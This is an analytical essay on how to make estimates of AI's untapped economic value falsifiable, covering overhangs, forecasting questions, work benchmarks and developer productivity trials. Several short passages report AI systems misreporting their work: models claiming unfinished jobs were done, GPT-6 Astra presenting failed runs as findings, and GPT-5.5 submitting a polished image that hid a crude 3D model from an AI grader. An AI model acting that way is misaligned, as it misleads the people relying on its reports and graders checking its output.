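No number of failed attempts can prove that a model has no untapped capability, because someone might later find a better prompt. A narrower claim can be shown to be false, for example that a given model will gain at least 20 points on a given test within three weeks of engineering work and with a budget of 10 million tokens per task. A result like METR's comparison would count against that claim.

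### Computing power waiting to be used

Hardware overhang is an older idea from debates about how suddenly very powerful AI might arrive. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. For example, if such a system needs 10,000 chips and arrives when the world has 10 million suitable ones, their owners could soon run 1,000 copies, compared with just one if only 10,000 chips existed.

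Other writers use the term differently. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies it to new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, objects that the term has no agreed definition and suggests that the best candidate is how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs. Checking estimates based on these definitions requires data on the stock of chips, progress in algorithms, and the money and time needed to expand training runs.

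AI Impacts' version requires a large stock of chips that owners could divert quickly, and software that arrives suddenly, while those owners still have chips to spare. Such a stock probably existed before ChatGPT. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, notes that factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown a thousandfold, but Newman's chart shows that this took about three and a half years, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. That was extremely fast for an industry, but it did not happen overnight.

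Most recent evidence suggests that AI hardware is not sitting idle. In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude complained that they were hitting five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Anthropic would have little reason to limit these customers if it had spare chips.

Chips that are already in use can still be diverted, though. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. Giving them the rest would at least double their supply, but much of it already serves cloud customers or decides which posts and adverts people see, and its owners would want to be paid. Building more takes time, and Epoch AI expects lead times to lengthen with each tenfold increase in scale.

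A shortage today doesn't rule out every kind of overhang. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that training may need far more computing power than running the finished system, so the developer could later use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI systems able to do all AI research could speed up progress through better software, even with hardware held constant.

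The argument has also served as a reason to build AI faster. The reasoning is that if the most capable systems always use a large share of the world's chips, no backlog can build up, and people have time to adapt. The book's website rejects this, partly because a system that needs a huge number of chips might soon find algorithms that need far fewer. It adds that OpenAI's Sam Altman used the argument in 2023 and then rushed to build much more hardware, the opposite of what someone worried about a backlog would do.

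The claim about existing chips would look wrong if the largest training runs already used most of the suitable hardware, or if a much more efficient algorithm appeared and capabilities still rose only as fast as companies built data centres. The claim about undiscovered algorithms is much harder to test. According to a reply under *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a developer with arbitrarily good methods could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so a statement about hardware means little unless it specifies the algorithms.

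The shortage of chips affects the usage gap. Raising every ChatGPT Plus subscriber to the 95th percentile of use would take about 3.6 times as many reasoning tokens, if use follows a lognormal distribution. Companies that already limit heavy users couldn't supply that at today's prices without a lot more hardware or much more efficient models. An estimate that assumes everyone could become a power user should include the cost of the computing power they would need.

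## Rewriting an estimate so that it can fail

Most claims about untapped potential contain the word "could", so nobody can check them by waiting. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who suggest research topics, rates a question about whether AI could lead to very bad outcomes 3 out of 10 for measurability, partly because "could" might mean a chance of 10 percent or of 0.1 percent, or only that someone can imagine it happening. Claims about money have the same problem. A consultant who said that AI could add $2.9 trillion a year can still say so if output hasn't risen by 2030.

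Anyone deciding whether to rely on an estimate of AI's untapped potential can often make it checkable by rewriting it as a question with a definite answer.

### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters can check a question's wording with the clairvoyance test. The test supposes a clairvoyant who can see every future newspaper, survey result and meter reading but has no judgement of her own. A question passes if she could answer it without asking what it meant.

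"Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because she would have to ask what counts as decline. "Will the US lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings before 2050?" passes. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a more everyday example of a failing question, "Will Waymo expand to London?" The robotaxi company might issue a press release, get a testing permit and pick up its first paying passenger months apart, and any of these could count as expanding.

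She couldn't tell whether the Productivity Institute's estimate for closing Britain's "AI ambition gap" was right, even with every statistic Britain will ever publish. She would also need to know what counts as closing the gap, when the extra growth starts and how fast productivity would have grown otherwise.

### Six things to write down

A claim usually passes once the auditor has written down six things:

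1. The quantity, including its unit and whom it covers. Users of generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their work hours, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. Across all workers, Bick and Blandin put the saving at 1.4 percent. Both are "time saved by AI".
2. The date on which someone will look.
3. The threshold below (or above) which the claim was wrong.
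4. The data source, and what to use if its publisher stops or revises it.
5. The comparison case, such as an earlier reading or a similar group without AI.
6. The person or panel who settles disputes, preferably with no stake in the answer.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is a good model. It collects forecasts about AI from 339 experts, including what percentage of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. According to the question as reproduced in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the answer will come from a future round of the St. Louis Fed's survey or from a similar study that an appointed panel picks. The median expert forecast 18 percent and gave a one-in-four chance that the figure would be below 9 percent, so a low result would count against the forecast.

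Even this question had a problem with its baseline. The organisers told the experts that the current share was 2 percent, a figure from an early version of the survey paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1. The experts had forecast 4 percent for 2025, double the figure they had been given, but by the revised midpoint use had already reached that level. Their forecast of 18 percent for 2030 is nine times the old baseline and about four times the new one. The revised range is also too wide to show whether use in 2024 was above or below, say, 5 percent.

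The choice of judge can change an answer too. The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040, and the median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. But under the panel's rules, a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, has credibly reported it. If the institute takes until 2028, the answer for 2027 will be "no".

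Some questions can't be rewritten so that their answers can be checked, and it is better to admit this. Murphy and colleagues asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of credit cards, electricity or the Industrial Revolution, and announced in advance that they would never score the answers because the question was "inherently subjective".

They were less careful with another question. The experts had to forecast what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, which the paper reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. These are different, because an expert who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that it won't be the most common choice. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute, which runs the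 panel, for correcting the error.

### Why nobody can refute "value not yet captured"

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule something out, so that a possible observation could show it to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "all swans are white", which one black swan would refute, though no number of white ones can prove it. Its other example is "unicorns exist", which one unicorn would prove, but failing to find any in one place doesn't rule them out somewhere else.

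The claim "There is value in AI that nobody has captured yet" can be confirmed but not refuted, like the claim that unicorns exist. A firm that finds a profitable new use confirms it. If a thousand firms look and find nothing, it could still be true, because another firm might succeed, or one of the thousand might with next year's software. The claim is probably true, but it would be true of almost any technology, and it doesn't help anyone choose between an estimate of $1 trillion and one of $4 trillion.

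An estimate can be proved wrong if it specifies how large the gain will be, and where and when it will appear. For example, "This software will save our claims department at least 10 percent of its hours by next December" limits the claim to one department, one product and one year. If the department saves only 3 percent, the claim was wrong.

Even then, a determined defender can refuse to accept that the estimate has failed. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, concedes that nobody can ever conclusively disprove a theory, because its supporters can always say that the results are unreliable or that the discrepancy will "disappear with the advance of our understanding". He therefore proposed a rule that people should not adopt procedures that protect a statement against falsification. For an AI estimate, this means agreeing on the six items before anyone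 has seen the result.

### When every shortfall becomes a barrier

The usual way to protect a large estimate is to blame barriers to adoption. Suppose an estimator puts the ceiling at $100 billion a year and expects firms to realise $40 billion of it by 2030, leaving $60 billion untapped. In 2030 they have realised only $10 billion. If the ceiling stays at $100 billion, the headline figure for untapped potential is now $90 billion, 50% more than the estimator expected, even though AI has delivered only a quarter of the expected gains.

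The reason is that the estimator has two unknowns and one observation:

realised value = ceiling × (1 − share lost to barriers)

If $10 billion has been realised, a ceiling of $100 billion implies that barriers block 90 percent of the value, and a ceiling of $20 billion implies that they block 50 percent. Both fit the data perfectly, because the data rule out only a ceiling below $10 billion. Anyone who can adjust the estimate of the barriers afterwards can therefore keep any ceiling at or above that.

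OpenAI's account of the capability overhang is similarly hard to refute. It warns that the gap "may even widen" as some countries fall behind. Besides the sevenfold gap between heavy and typical subscribers, OpenAI reports that its own average employee uses 15 times as many reasoning tokens as a typical subscriber. Someone can always find a heavier user to compare with, so an auditor should fix the comparison user at the start and ask what result would lead OpenAI to say that the overhang had always been small.

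Barriers do exist, though. Factory owners took decades to rearrange their buildings around electric motors, so an auditor in 1900 who rejected every explanation based on barriers would have wrongly dismissed electricity's potential. Eloundou and colleagues warn that the need to invent new ways of working may also slow the spread of language models at first.

The explanation should lead to a new prediction. The encyclopedia gives Popper's example of Uranus, which strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, worked out where that planet had to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper contrasted this with Marxists who blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries without saying which actions they meant or what would happen next.

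Someone who says that legal rules are holding back AI in pharmacies can make predictions as specific as the astronomers'. Pharmacies in places with looser rules should already use AI more, and use should rise within a year or two of the rules being loosened. If neither happens, the rules weren't the main obstacle, and there is again reason to doubt the ceiling. Complaints about "organisational readiness" can't be tested until someone says how to recognise an organisation that is ready.

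### A ceiling as a conditional claim

Estimators can fairly reply that a ceiling is a conditional claim about what AI would be worth if people used it fully, so it makes no sense to fault it for not coming true. A bridge's 40-tonne rating is useful even if nothing heavier than 10 tonnes ever crosses it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, similarly describe existing estimates of AI's economy-wide effects as answers that begin "if genAI has these capabilities, then ...".

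This is right but incomplete. A manager who learns that a tool could save at most £200,000 a year can reject a £3 million price without forecasting adoption. Popper himself thought untestable ideas could be useful. By his account, the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun made no testable predictions at first, but astronomers later found ways to test it.

The condition in an estimate has to be defined without mentioning the result. "If firms use AI effectively, they will gain 10 percent" is true by definition when "effectively" means "so as to gain 10 percent". "If every claims handler has this software and two days' training" works as a condition because an outsider could check whether it held. The claim also has to stay conditional. Once the 10 percent is in the budget for 2028, it is a forecast, and people should judge it as one.

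A properly stated conditional claim can be tested on a small scale. An engineer can load a test beam, and a firm can give software to a random half of its staff. Testing such a claim on a whole economy is harder. In Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI and much less about how fast AI will progress. Their disagreement is mainly about the "then" part of the claim, so faster progress alone probably won't settle it.

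### Sorting the claims

Claims fall into four groups. Some have already been tested, and others will be testable by a known date. A few are testable in principle, but the effect is too small to detect. The rest are untestable as stated. The table groups the main methods by the claims people usually make with them.

| Method | Typical claim | Group | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure headlines | 80% of workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected | Untestable as stated | A share of tasks on which people use AI by a set year |
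| Exposure rankings | Paralegals are more exposed than barbers | Tested already | Higher-ranked jobs use AI more in the next survey |
| Money estimates, small | AI raises total factor productivity by 0.66% in ten years | Too small to detect | The saving on each task, measured in a trial |
| Money estimates, large | AI could generate $2.9tn a year by 2030 | Untestable as stated | Hours saved by 2030 |
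| Diffusion curves | 35% of US firms will use AI in October 2027 | Testable by a date | The claim as it stands |
| Usage gap | Typical users get little of AI's value | Untestable as stated | Light users who receive training get 10% more done |
| Elicitation gap | This model can do more than tests show | Untestable as stated | A set gain on a named test, with a set budget |
| Hardware overhang | Existing chips could run far more powerful AI | Untestable as stated | A set jump in ability within a year, with little growth in chips |

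A method can move from one group to another when new data appear. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls exposure scores "conjecture" and argues that nobody can yet compare them with evidence. That argument is now partly out of date. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, September 2026) published the first task-by-task measures of AI use from a national survey, and exposure scores explained some of the variation but far from all of it.

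For diffusion curves, "testable by a date" covers the near-term readings, not the final level of adoption.

### Effects too small to see

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent over ten years has a date and a number, and still nobody can test it against national statistics. It comes to 0.066 percentage points a year. Suppose that productivity growth varies from year to year, for reasons unrelated to AI, with a standard deviation of one point. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1/√n. For the extra growth to equal two standard errors, a common standard for telling an effect from noise:

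years needed = (2 ÷ extra growth per year)²

| Estimate | Extra growth, points a year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.066 | About 920 |
| The Productivity Institute | 0.5 to 0.7 | 8 to 16 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | About 9 |
| Anthropic, original estimate | 1.08 | About 3½ |

These figures are generous because they assume that economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which they don't. Even after that many years, noise would have a 50% chance of pushing the measured gain below the line. Acemoglu's gain ends after ten years in any case.

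Large estimates are therefore easier to refute than small ones. Ten years of flat productivity would count against a forecast of an extra percentage point of growth a year, whereas a forecast of almost no gain would look right in most years whatever AI was doing. Anthropic's estimate is somewhat harder to refute because it assumes that everyone will have adopted AI by the end of the decade, so flat productivity wouldn't refute it if half the workforce still didn't use AI.

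The better approach is to test the inputs. A 27 percent saving on a task is large enough for an ordinary trial to detect. It shrinks to a fraction of a percent only when multiplied by the formula's other inputs, and researchers can study each of those separately. They can't check the multiplication this way, including whether workers do anything useful with the saved time.

### Two claims rewritten

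Here are the 80 percent headline and McKinsey's $2.9 trillion as questions that a clairvoyant could answer.

| | "80% of workers could have 10% of their tasks affected" | "$2.9 trillion a year by 2030" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of US workers in occupations where people use generative AI for at least 10% of tasks | Time that US workers report saving with generative AI, as a share of all work hours |
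| Date | Last survey of 2030 | Last survey of 2030 |
| Threshold | 80% | 13% |
| Source | The task survey by Bick and colleagues, or the closest national equivalent | Harvard's tracker, or the closest national equivalent |
| Comparison | The same calculation for 2026 | 2.1% in August 2026 |
| Who decides | Three labour economists with no part in the estimate | The same three |

The 80 percent question also needs a rule for when a task counts, for example that at least half of the workers who do it use AI for it. That threshold is arbitrary, so the auditor should also show the answer for a quarter and three quarters.

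Replacing "could" with "do" in the headline loses most of what Eloundou and colleagues were measuring. If the answer in 2030 is "no", their ratings might still be right, since people often ignore useful tools. A "yes" wouldn't confirm the ratings either, because workers may use AI for a task without halving the time it takes. Testing whether AI could halve that time requires giving it the tasks and timing the results.

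The 13 percent in the other question is a rough conversion of McKinsey's estimate. Leaving out older kinds of automation reduces McKinsey's $2.9 trillion to $1.4 trillion, and reducing its 27 percent of hours in the same proportion gives about 13 percent.

That translation drops the dollar values and the robots, and it replaces any measure of output with workers' guesses about their own time. The most serious problem is that the survey misses jobs AI has taken over completely. If a company replaces its whole support team with software, nobody is left in those jobs to report a saving, so the measured gain is zero. An auditor who used this question alone could reject an estimate that had come true.

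Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance in *Edge Master Class 2015*. He found that the questions people can settle clearly tend to be about small things, such as the yield on Spanish bonds, which stands in for the future of the eurozone. He proposes asking a cluster of small questions whose answers each shift the larger debate a little. For the $2.9 trillion estimate, these might cover reported time savings, employment in the occupations that use AI most, and the share of workers who use it every day. Metaculus already collects forecasts of that share in *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be*.

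Choosing the questions in a cluster takes skill. For McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Conditional Trees*, 21 AI experts and three very accurate general forecasters helped to produce 75 questions about AI risk, selected because the answers would change their minds substantially. Tetlock suggests asking both sides in advance how likely they think each answer is. Suppose that people who believe the $2.9 trillion estimate give a 70 percent chance that 40 percent of US workers will use AI daily in 2030, and sceptics give 20 percent. A "yes" would then multiply the odds that the believers are right by 3.5, and a "no" would cut those odds by about 60 percent. If both sides gave 60 percent, the answer would be no evidence of who was right, however well the question was worded.

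## Testing the ceiling by giving AI the work

Every ceiling depends on a claim that AI can do certain tasks. The most direct check is to give AI some of those tasks and have people who know the job judge the results. This takes far more work than rating tasks, because each task needs real files, a professional's version for comparison and graders who may spend an hour on one answer. So the ratings cover nearly 20,000 tasks, while each test covers a few hundred.

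### Office work against a professional's version

The broadest test is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. They were chosen from the nine sectors that each make up more than 5 percent of US GDP, and have the largest wage bills among the occupations there that are done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

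For the published scores, experts from the same occupation compared an AI's version with a professional's on 220 of the tasks, without being told which was which. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4. *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra.

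The grading is noisy. Two experts comparing the same pair agree only 71 percent of the time. Some experts could probably also guess which version came from an AI, since Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

A win rate isn't a time saving, and the exposure ratings are about time. Patwardhan and colleagues offer a way to convert one into the other. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough:

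expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's own time

The share of results the expert accepts is w. On the 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a result, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as an expert if nobody checked its work. With review and a w of 39 percent, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is 11 percent less than an expert working alone.

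The exposure rubric requires halving the time, which would take a w of about 78 percent. If a tie counts as acceptable and reviews take as long as before, GPT-5.2 falls short of that and GPT-5.4 passes. At GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent, the expected time is about 175 minutes, a saving of 57 percent. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the required w drops to 56 percent, and GPT-5.2 passes too. So a rating of "exposed" may have been wrong for tasks like these in 2025 and right a year later. But these times are calculated, and nobody timed experts who worked this way.

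The formula also implies a limit on how much time AI can save while people still check its work. Even a model that never failed would cut the time only from 404 minutes to 113.5, a saving of 72 percent. That is less than the 80 percent average saving Claude estimated from its own conversations.

Multiplying 84.9 percent by the $3 trillion would not give a valid ceiling, because GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on private data, a company's own software or talking to colleagues. Its requests also include all the background a worker would normally have to find out. When the team cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the context.

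### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that clients paid for. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, bought samples of their past work and added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. They kept 240 projects in 23 categories, including product design, animation and architecture. The projects had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5), and their average price was $633.

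The graders see the client's brief, the professional's work and the AI's, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The AI gets no partial credit. Graders agree with one another more than 94 percent of the time. The best system at launch completed six of the projects, or 2.5 percent.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer results of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the same update in July but gave 16.1 percent for Fable 5.

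At that success rate, Fable 5 may not save money yet. The testers let it spend up to $150 on each project. Because roughly five in six attempts fail, using the whole budget every time would bring AI fees to about $950 per accepted project, more than the average client paid. Actual spending was presumably lower, since the testers set the cap so that most projects would finish within it.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human graders with an AI. It tuned the AI judge on older models until its average matched the human average, then used it on two models that weren't part of the tuning. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.3 percent and 8.3 percent. One reason is that GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude, which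 a grader has to open the 3D file to notice.

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. AI task ratings are also more dependable for rankings than for absolute levels, so an estimator who needs a level should pay for human graders.

### Work from one institute's staff

Benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Epoch AI has partly avoided this problem by testing AI on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the first of these tests, in which researcher Anson Ho tried to automate three of the institute's tasks. The AI agents failed all three.

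In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards on average. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. All of these results would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted them. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

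*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they chose their own output over better work by people.

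The result of "none on any task" slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task before the October report. Fable 5.1 could usually do that task acceptably in one try, and the institute now partly automates it. If a tester removes each task that AI masters, only tasks that AI fails will remain. An estimator should put the removed tasks back before using the result to measure how much AI can do. The sample is also a single small employer whose work is mostly research about AI.

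### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85 percent and 6 percent

GPT-5.5 wins or ties 84.9 percent of comparisons on GDPval and completes 6.3 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work on a computer. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares them with a third test, APEX-Agents. Most of the difference in scores comes from how the testers built the tests.

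| Test | Source of the tasks | Context supplied | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals wrote them, based on their work | Everything needed | Experts choose the better version or call a tie | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Everything needed | People decide if a client would accept it | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them | Needed files mixed with irrelevant ones | An AI checks a list of facts | 30% (Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
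| Epoch AI's staff work | Regular tasks at one institute | The model has to gather it | People score it against staff standards | About 82% (Fable 5.2) |

The choice of tasks matters most, and none of the averages from the benchmarks below describes the whole economy. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that graders can look at or listen to in a web browser. This excludes back-end programming, where AI is strong, and leaves a lot of 3D modeling and video work, where it is weak. APEX-Agents used AI to make its tasks harder. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12 percent. They deliberately left out government work, one of the sectors in which Patwardhan and colleagues had found the strongest models nearly as good as experts.

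Task length explains less of AI's success than one might expect. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours, but on the Remote Labor Index, their success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. Models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

The same performance can produce very different scores depending on whether partial credit counts. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 90 percent, but it meets all ten only 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). At Fable 5.2's 82 percent, it would meet all ten about 14 percent of the time. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which tests office workflows across several apps, ranks models only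 on tasks they complete fully and uses partial credit only for finding faults.

Reliability matters separately from average quality. A worker who knows that 15 percent of an AI's reports will be worse than her own still has to read all of them unless the AI can identify the bad ones, which it often can't. According to Zapier, one analysis found that in 72 percent of Claude Opus's failures and 91 percent of Gemini's, the model reported the job as done when it wasn't. Rare but severe mistakes add to the problem. Experts classed about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing GDPval entries, or very roughly 2 percent of all its entries, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

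Pass rates are the better measure of what AI can take over entirely. Average scores are more useful for judging how much AI might help someone who will check and finish the work, but they don't measure the time saved.

### Timing people with and without AI

Exposure ratings are estimates of whether a person with AI can do a task in half the time. The most reliable way to test them is to time people in a randomised trial, where chance decides who uses AI or which tasks allow it, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

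METR ran the best-known trial with software developers in early 2025. It had 16 experienced open-source programmers work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* gives an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20 percent, according to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026).

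Surveys of realised value depend on this kind of belief. In Harvard's tracker, workers report time savings equal to 2.1 percent of work hours, but if they misjudge as badly as these programmers did, they could be losing time instead. A trial with 16 people is too small to show how common the error is, but it is a good reason to time a sample of the workers a survey covers.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included a slowdown. METR (2026) calls the data unreliable, mainly because more and more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report*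 (2026) adds that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a less meaningful measure.

A trial understates the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it would help with most. For example, if AI would halve the time for four of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and do nothing for the rest, her true saving is 20 percent. If she withholds three of those four, the trial covers only seven tasks and measures a saving of 7 percent. The 18 and 4 percent are therefore probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6 percent speed-up overall, and 12 percent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The remaining tasks still gained less than the developers expected.

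Customer support is the other much-quoted case. The 14 percent gain that Acemoglu used comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of about 5,000 support agents at a software company. The company gave different agents the AI assistant at different times, and the researchers compared those who had it with those who didn't yet, so the study wasn't a randomised trial, though writers often list it as one. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced gained 34 percent, and the most experienced hardly anything.

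Resolving 14 percent more problems per hour means spending about 12 percent less time on each. The novices' 34 percent gain means about 25 percent less time, still well short of the 50 percent threshold. In METR's second trial, the most favourable end of the range for returning developers was a 38 percent cut in time. Earlier trials found time savings of 40 percent in writing and 56 percent in programming, on short, self-contained tasks.

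An estimator who assumes that everyone saves at least half the time on exposed work is assuming more than most of these workers achieved. But these results don't prove that the 2023 ratings were wrong about particular tasks, because the ratings apply task by task and a support agent's hour includes work that AI doesn't affect.

### What a failed test rules out, and for how long

A test can refute a claim that AI can do a given task now if the claim specifies the model, the software around it and the budget. An E1 rating in the exposure rubric can be tested this way, since it means that a chatbot alone halves the time a task takes. If professionals try the task with a current chatbot and don't halve their time, the rating is wrong for that model.

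An E2 rating refers to extra software that may not exist yet, so no test of today's tools can refute it until that software is built. The latest Remote Labor Index runs gave models a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised each draft, so failures there are evidence of limits in models with added software, not just in chatbots alone.

A failure on the Remote Labor Index also doesn't refute an exposure rating, because only the index requires AI to finish the job alone. An architect might reject an AI's floor plan as finished work but still halve her drafting time by correcting it instead of starting from scratch. Mazeika and colleagues say that their test measures automation of whole projects, and that other tests are better evidence of AI's potential to help workers.

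Test results also go out of date, and failures do so much faster than successes. The best Remote Labor Index score was 2.5 percent in October 2025, about 4 percent in February 2026 and 15.8 percent by July. Before the July result, when scores had plateaued, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, one of the index's researchers, told HRD America not to expect "a rapid jump" (*Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*). A manager who decided at launch that AI couldn't do freelance design work would have been relying on a score that rose about sixfold in nine months.

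Better models explain only part of that rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first runs had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software installed, while the July runs allowed 24 hours. But the testers had already extended the limit by the time Opus 4.5 scored about 4 percent. The July models scored between 6.3 and 15.8 percent with similar set-ups, so differences between models clearly matter a lot.

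Anyone who lowers a ceiling because AI failed a test should record the date, model, set-up and budget with the result, and repeat the test when a much stronger model comes out. Human trials are getting harder to repeat because METR's developers increasingly won't do the half of the work that must be done without AI. One option is to randomise something they will accept, such as access to a newer tool, and measure the gain over the old one. This wouldn't measure the full gain over working without AI.

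## Testing exposure scores against adoption and jobs

Trials and benchmarks cover a few hundred tasks at a time. A cheaper but less direct way to check exposure scores is to compare them with AI use and employment across the workforce since 2023. If the scores are accurate, people should use AI more for work with high scores. If that use changes how many workers employers need, the scores should also predict changes in hiring or unemployment. So far they predict AI use moderately well. Researchers still dispute whether they predict changes in employment, partly because jobs with high scores have a lot in common besides their exposure to AI.

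### What people use Claude for

Anthropic found that 97 percent of Claude use falls on tasks that the 2023 ratings class as feasible. Much of that overlap could occur by chance, because the ratings class so many tasks as feasible. GPT-4 put about 15 percent of all O*NET tasks in E1 (a chatbot alone halves the time) and 41 percent in E2 (extra software is needed), so people picking tasks at random would choose a feasible one about 56 percent of the time.

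| 2023 rating | Share of all tasks | Share of Claude use | Use relative to random picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 15% | 68% | 4.5 times |
| E2 | 41% | 29% | 0.7 times |
| E0 (not feasible) | 44% | 3% | 0.07 times |

People clearly favour E1 tasks, but this is a weak test of the ratings. Much of E0 is manual or face-to-face work, which can't be done in a chat window. Claude's users also do a lot of computing work, where 94 percent of tasks are feasible, so a programmer who used Claude for a random selection of her own tasks would have almost as high a share of feasible tasks as the real users did. The comparison also leaves out the feasible tasks for which nobody uses Claude.

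Sorting conversations into tasks is also unreliable. Bick and colleagues point out that the sorting software has the text of a chat but usually not the user's job. It classed more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of US workers are in occupations whose O*NET list includes that task. A lawyer's chat about tidying up a contract would probably be classed this way. Such generic text work is typical of E1, so the 68 percent may be too high.

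### Asking workers instead

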